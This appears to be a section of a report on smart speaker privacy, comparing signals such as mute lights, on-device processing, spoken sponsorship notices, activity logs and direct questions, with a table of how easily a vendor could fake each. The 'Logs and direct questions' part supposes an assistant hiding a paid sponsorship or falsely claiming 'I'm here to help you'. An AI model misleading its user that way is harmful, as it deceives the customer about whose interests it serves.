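A speaker could protect its owner by processing speech on the device instead of sending it elsewhere. *Hey Kimya, Is My Smart Speaker Spying on Me?* (De Vaere and Perrig, 2023) describes a way to isolate a device's sensors and make it erase what they pick up, without changing the hardware. Another prototype, PrivacyMic, filters out audible sound before it reaches any processor, so a device can work using only inaudible sound.

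Such protection can work well without the owner being able to see it. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* suggests that PrivacyMic's filter is unlikely to increase trust, because most people can't see what a circuit does to a signal. PrivacyMic could therefore protect a family that remained suspicious of it. Candid Mic, by contrast, reassured people with a power cut that was partly staged.

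An owner can disconnect the speaker from the internet and see whether it still sets a timer. If it does, it doesn't need a server for that task, but it may still use one whenever it is connected, as Alexa devices do for every recorded request.

### Separate voices and spoken notices

None of these designs shows a customer that a café is involved in her order. Cuadra and colleagues point out that thousands of developers reach people through an assistant with a single voice. Alexa could instead announce, "This is Corner Café's skill," and the skill could then speak in its own voice.

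The evidence that a new voice and a spoken name would help is indirect. It comes from Nass's experiment with computer voices and from the *Jeopardy!* skill that most people recognised as a third party's. The spoken name matters because a new voice alone might sound like another of Amazon's characters. The customer would not learn from either what the café does with her address.

A dishonest developer could imitate Alexa's voice, so the announcement should come from Amazon before the skill starts. Amazon would then be vouching for another company's identity, much as Apple does with its orange dot. Amazon has less reason to be candid when its own interests are involved, such as when explaining why it chose that café for a customer who hadn't named one.

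A spoken notice of sponsorship would reveal the advertiser. Saying "This roaster paid for the suggestion" takes about three seconds, and if the device says it before naming the coffee, the customer can ask for an alternative before choosing. Many people may still follow the suggestion, as in the book experiments.

A customer who hears a notice that somebody paid for a suggestion can generally believe it, because a vendor has little to gain from falsely disclosing a payment. Silence is much weaker evidence that nobody paid, because an undisclosed advertisement sounds the same as an unpaid suggestion. Similarly, a blue light on an Echo is good evidence that the speaker is sending audio, but the absence of the light is only weak evidence that it isn't.

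### Logs and direct questions

An activity log lets users see afterwards what happened. Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* cites data from Ammari and colleagues (2019), in which 26.8% of users did not know they could delete their device's history and only 11% had done so. About half of the Saudi participants checked logs or adjusted settings. The others didn't know how or gave up, and one complained of "too many choices".

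Logs can include recordings made by mistake, which reflect badly on the vendor. A vendor could leave these out, but researchers can check for omissions by comparing the log with a speaker's lights and network traffic. Amazon's and Google's logs passed that test in 2020. Logs don't show what the vendor did with a recording afterwards.

The customer could also ask the assistant, "Whom do you work for?" This is the easiest method to use, but also the easiest to fake, because the vendor controls the software that answers and can have it say "I'm here to help you" whether or not it has a sponsor. Even an honest vendor's assistant might answer wrongly if that software has no access to the rules that rank products.

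Narrower questions are more useful. If a customer asks, "Did anyone pay for that suggestion?", the answer has to be true or false, and it goes into the log. If she asks, "What is the cheapest coffee with good reviews?", she can check the price herself. A vendor can still lie in answer to either question, but it risks leaving a record of a specific false statement.

### Which signals could a vendor fake?

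The table ranks the options by how hard it would be for the vendor to mislead the owner, from hardest to easiest, and applies each to the coffee order. The ranking of neighbouring rows is debatable, and a badly made shutter would rank lower than a well-audited log.

| Option | How the vendor could mislead the owner | What it reveals in the coffee order |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's own cover on a camera | It couldn't, as long as the cover is opaque | No party |
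| Unplugging the speaker | Hide a battery | No party, and no coffee arrives |
| Visible break in the microphone's power | Hide a battery or another microphone | No party |
| Built-in mute button and lights | Wire them differently from its description | Audio is going to Amazon, though the light doesn't name it |
| Processing on the device | Send data anyway, or start after an update | No party, and the café still needs the order |
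| Activity log | Leave out entries | Amazon has kept the request, and anyone with the password can read it |
| Separate voice or spoken name | Use the wrong voice or name | The café |
| Spoken notice of sponsorship | Say nothing | The advertiser |
| Asking the assistant | Give a false answer | Any party, including the payment processor, if the answer is true |

The signals that are hardest to fake reveal the least about who profits, mostly because of what they measure. A microphone needs power and a camera needs light, so a device can be designed to show when the power or light is cut off. If a coffee roaster pays Amazon, the payment changes a contract and a ranking program, but the speaker doesn't have to look or sound any different.

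Someone could therefore own a Candid Mic that listens only when opened, open it only to order coffee, and still get the expensive brand. She would be right that nobody had listened to her dinner conversation. But if she took this as a sign that the assistant was also choosing coffee in her interest, the better microphone would have made her judgment of whom the assistant serves less accurate.

### What the signals cost

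Most signals take away some of the convenience that people bought the device for. Participants in *Blackout and Obfuscator* complained that they would have to check whether a control was on, turn it off and then speak. One participant couldn't see how to tell a speaker without power from one that had missed its wake word. After a power cut, people had to wait for the speaker to restart, which one participant expected to find "especially irritating".

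Besides taking time, turning a speaker off can deprive people of functions they rely on. One of the Saudi participants used his for reminders to take diabetes medication, which it can't give while unplugged. Candid Mic needs light and a free hand, so it would not suit a dark bedroom or a cook whose hands are covered in flour. Some controls are also socially awkward to use. An early version of Obfuscator was a small cage with a door, and people who tried it thought that shutting the door would make them look worried about privacy.

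A three-second spoken notice that plays ten times a day takes up only three and a half minutes a week, but people are likely to stop listening to it long before the week is over. A speaker could instead make announcements only when something changes, such as the first time a skill takes over or when a new sponsor appears. This would keep the announcements noticeable, but a guest who arrived the day after one would miss it.

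Asking the owner to decide about everything is worse still. The older adults who judged information flows with Cuadra and colleagues found the task more tiring than any of their earlier interviews, even though the cards covered only a small fraction of the possible flows. One said, "This is worse than going to school," and another needed a second call to finish. The researchers conclude that giving people full control over every transfer is impractical, and that devices should meet their expectations by default.

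Some of those defaults would be easy to choose. All five participants refused to let Amazon's staff see answers meant for their doctor, so a speaker that blocked that transfer would have suited them all without having to ask. Where participants disagreed, a speaker could start with the protective setting and ask once, when a feature first needed the information.
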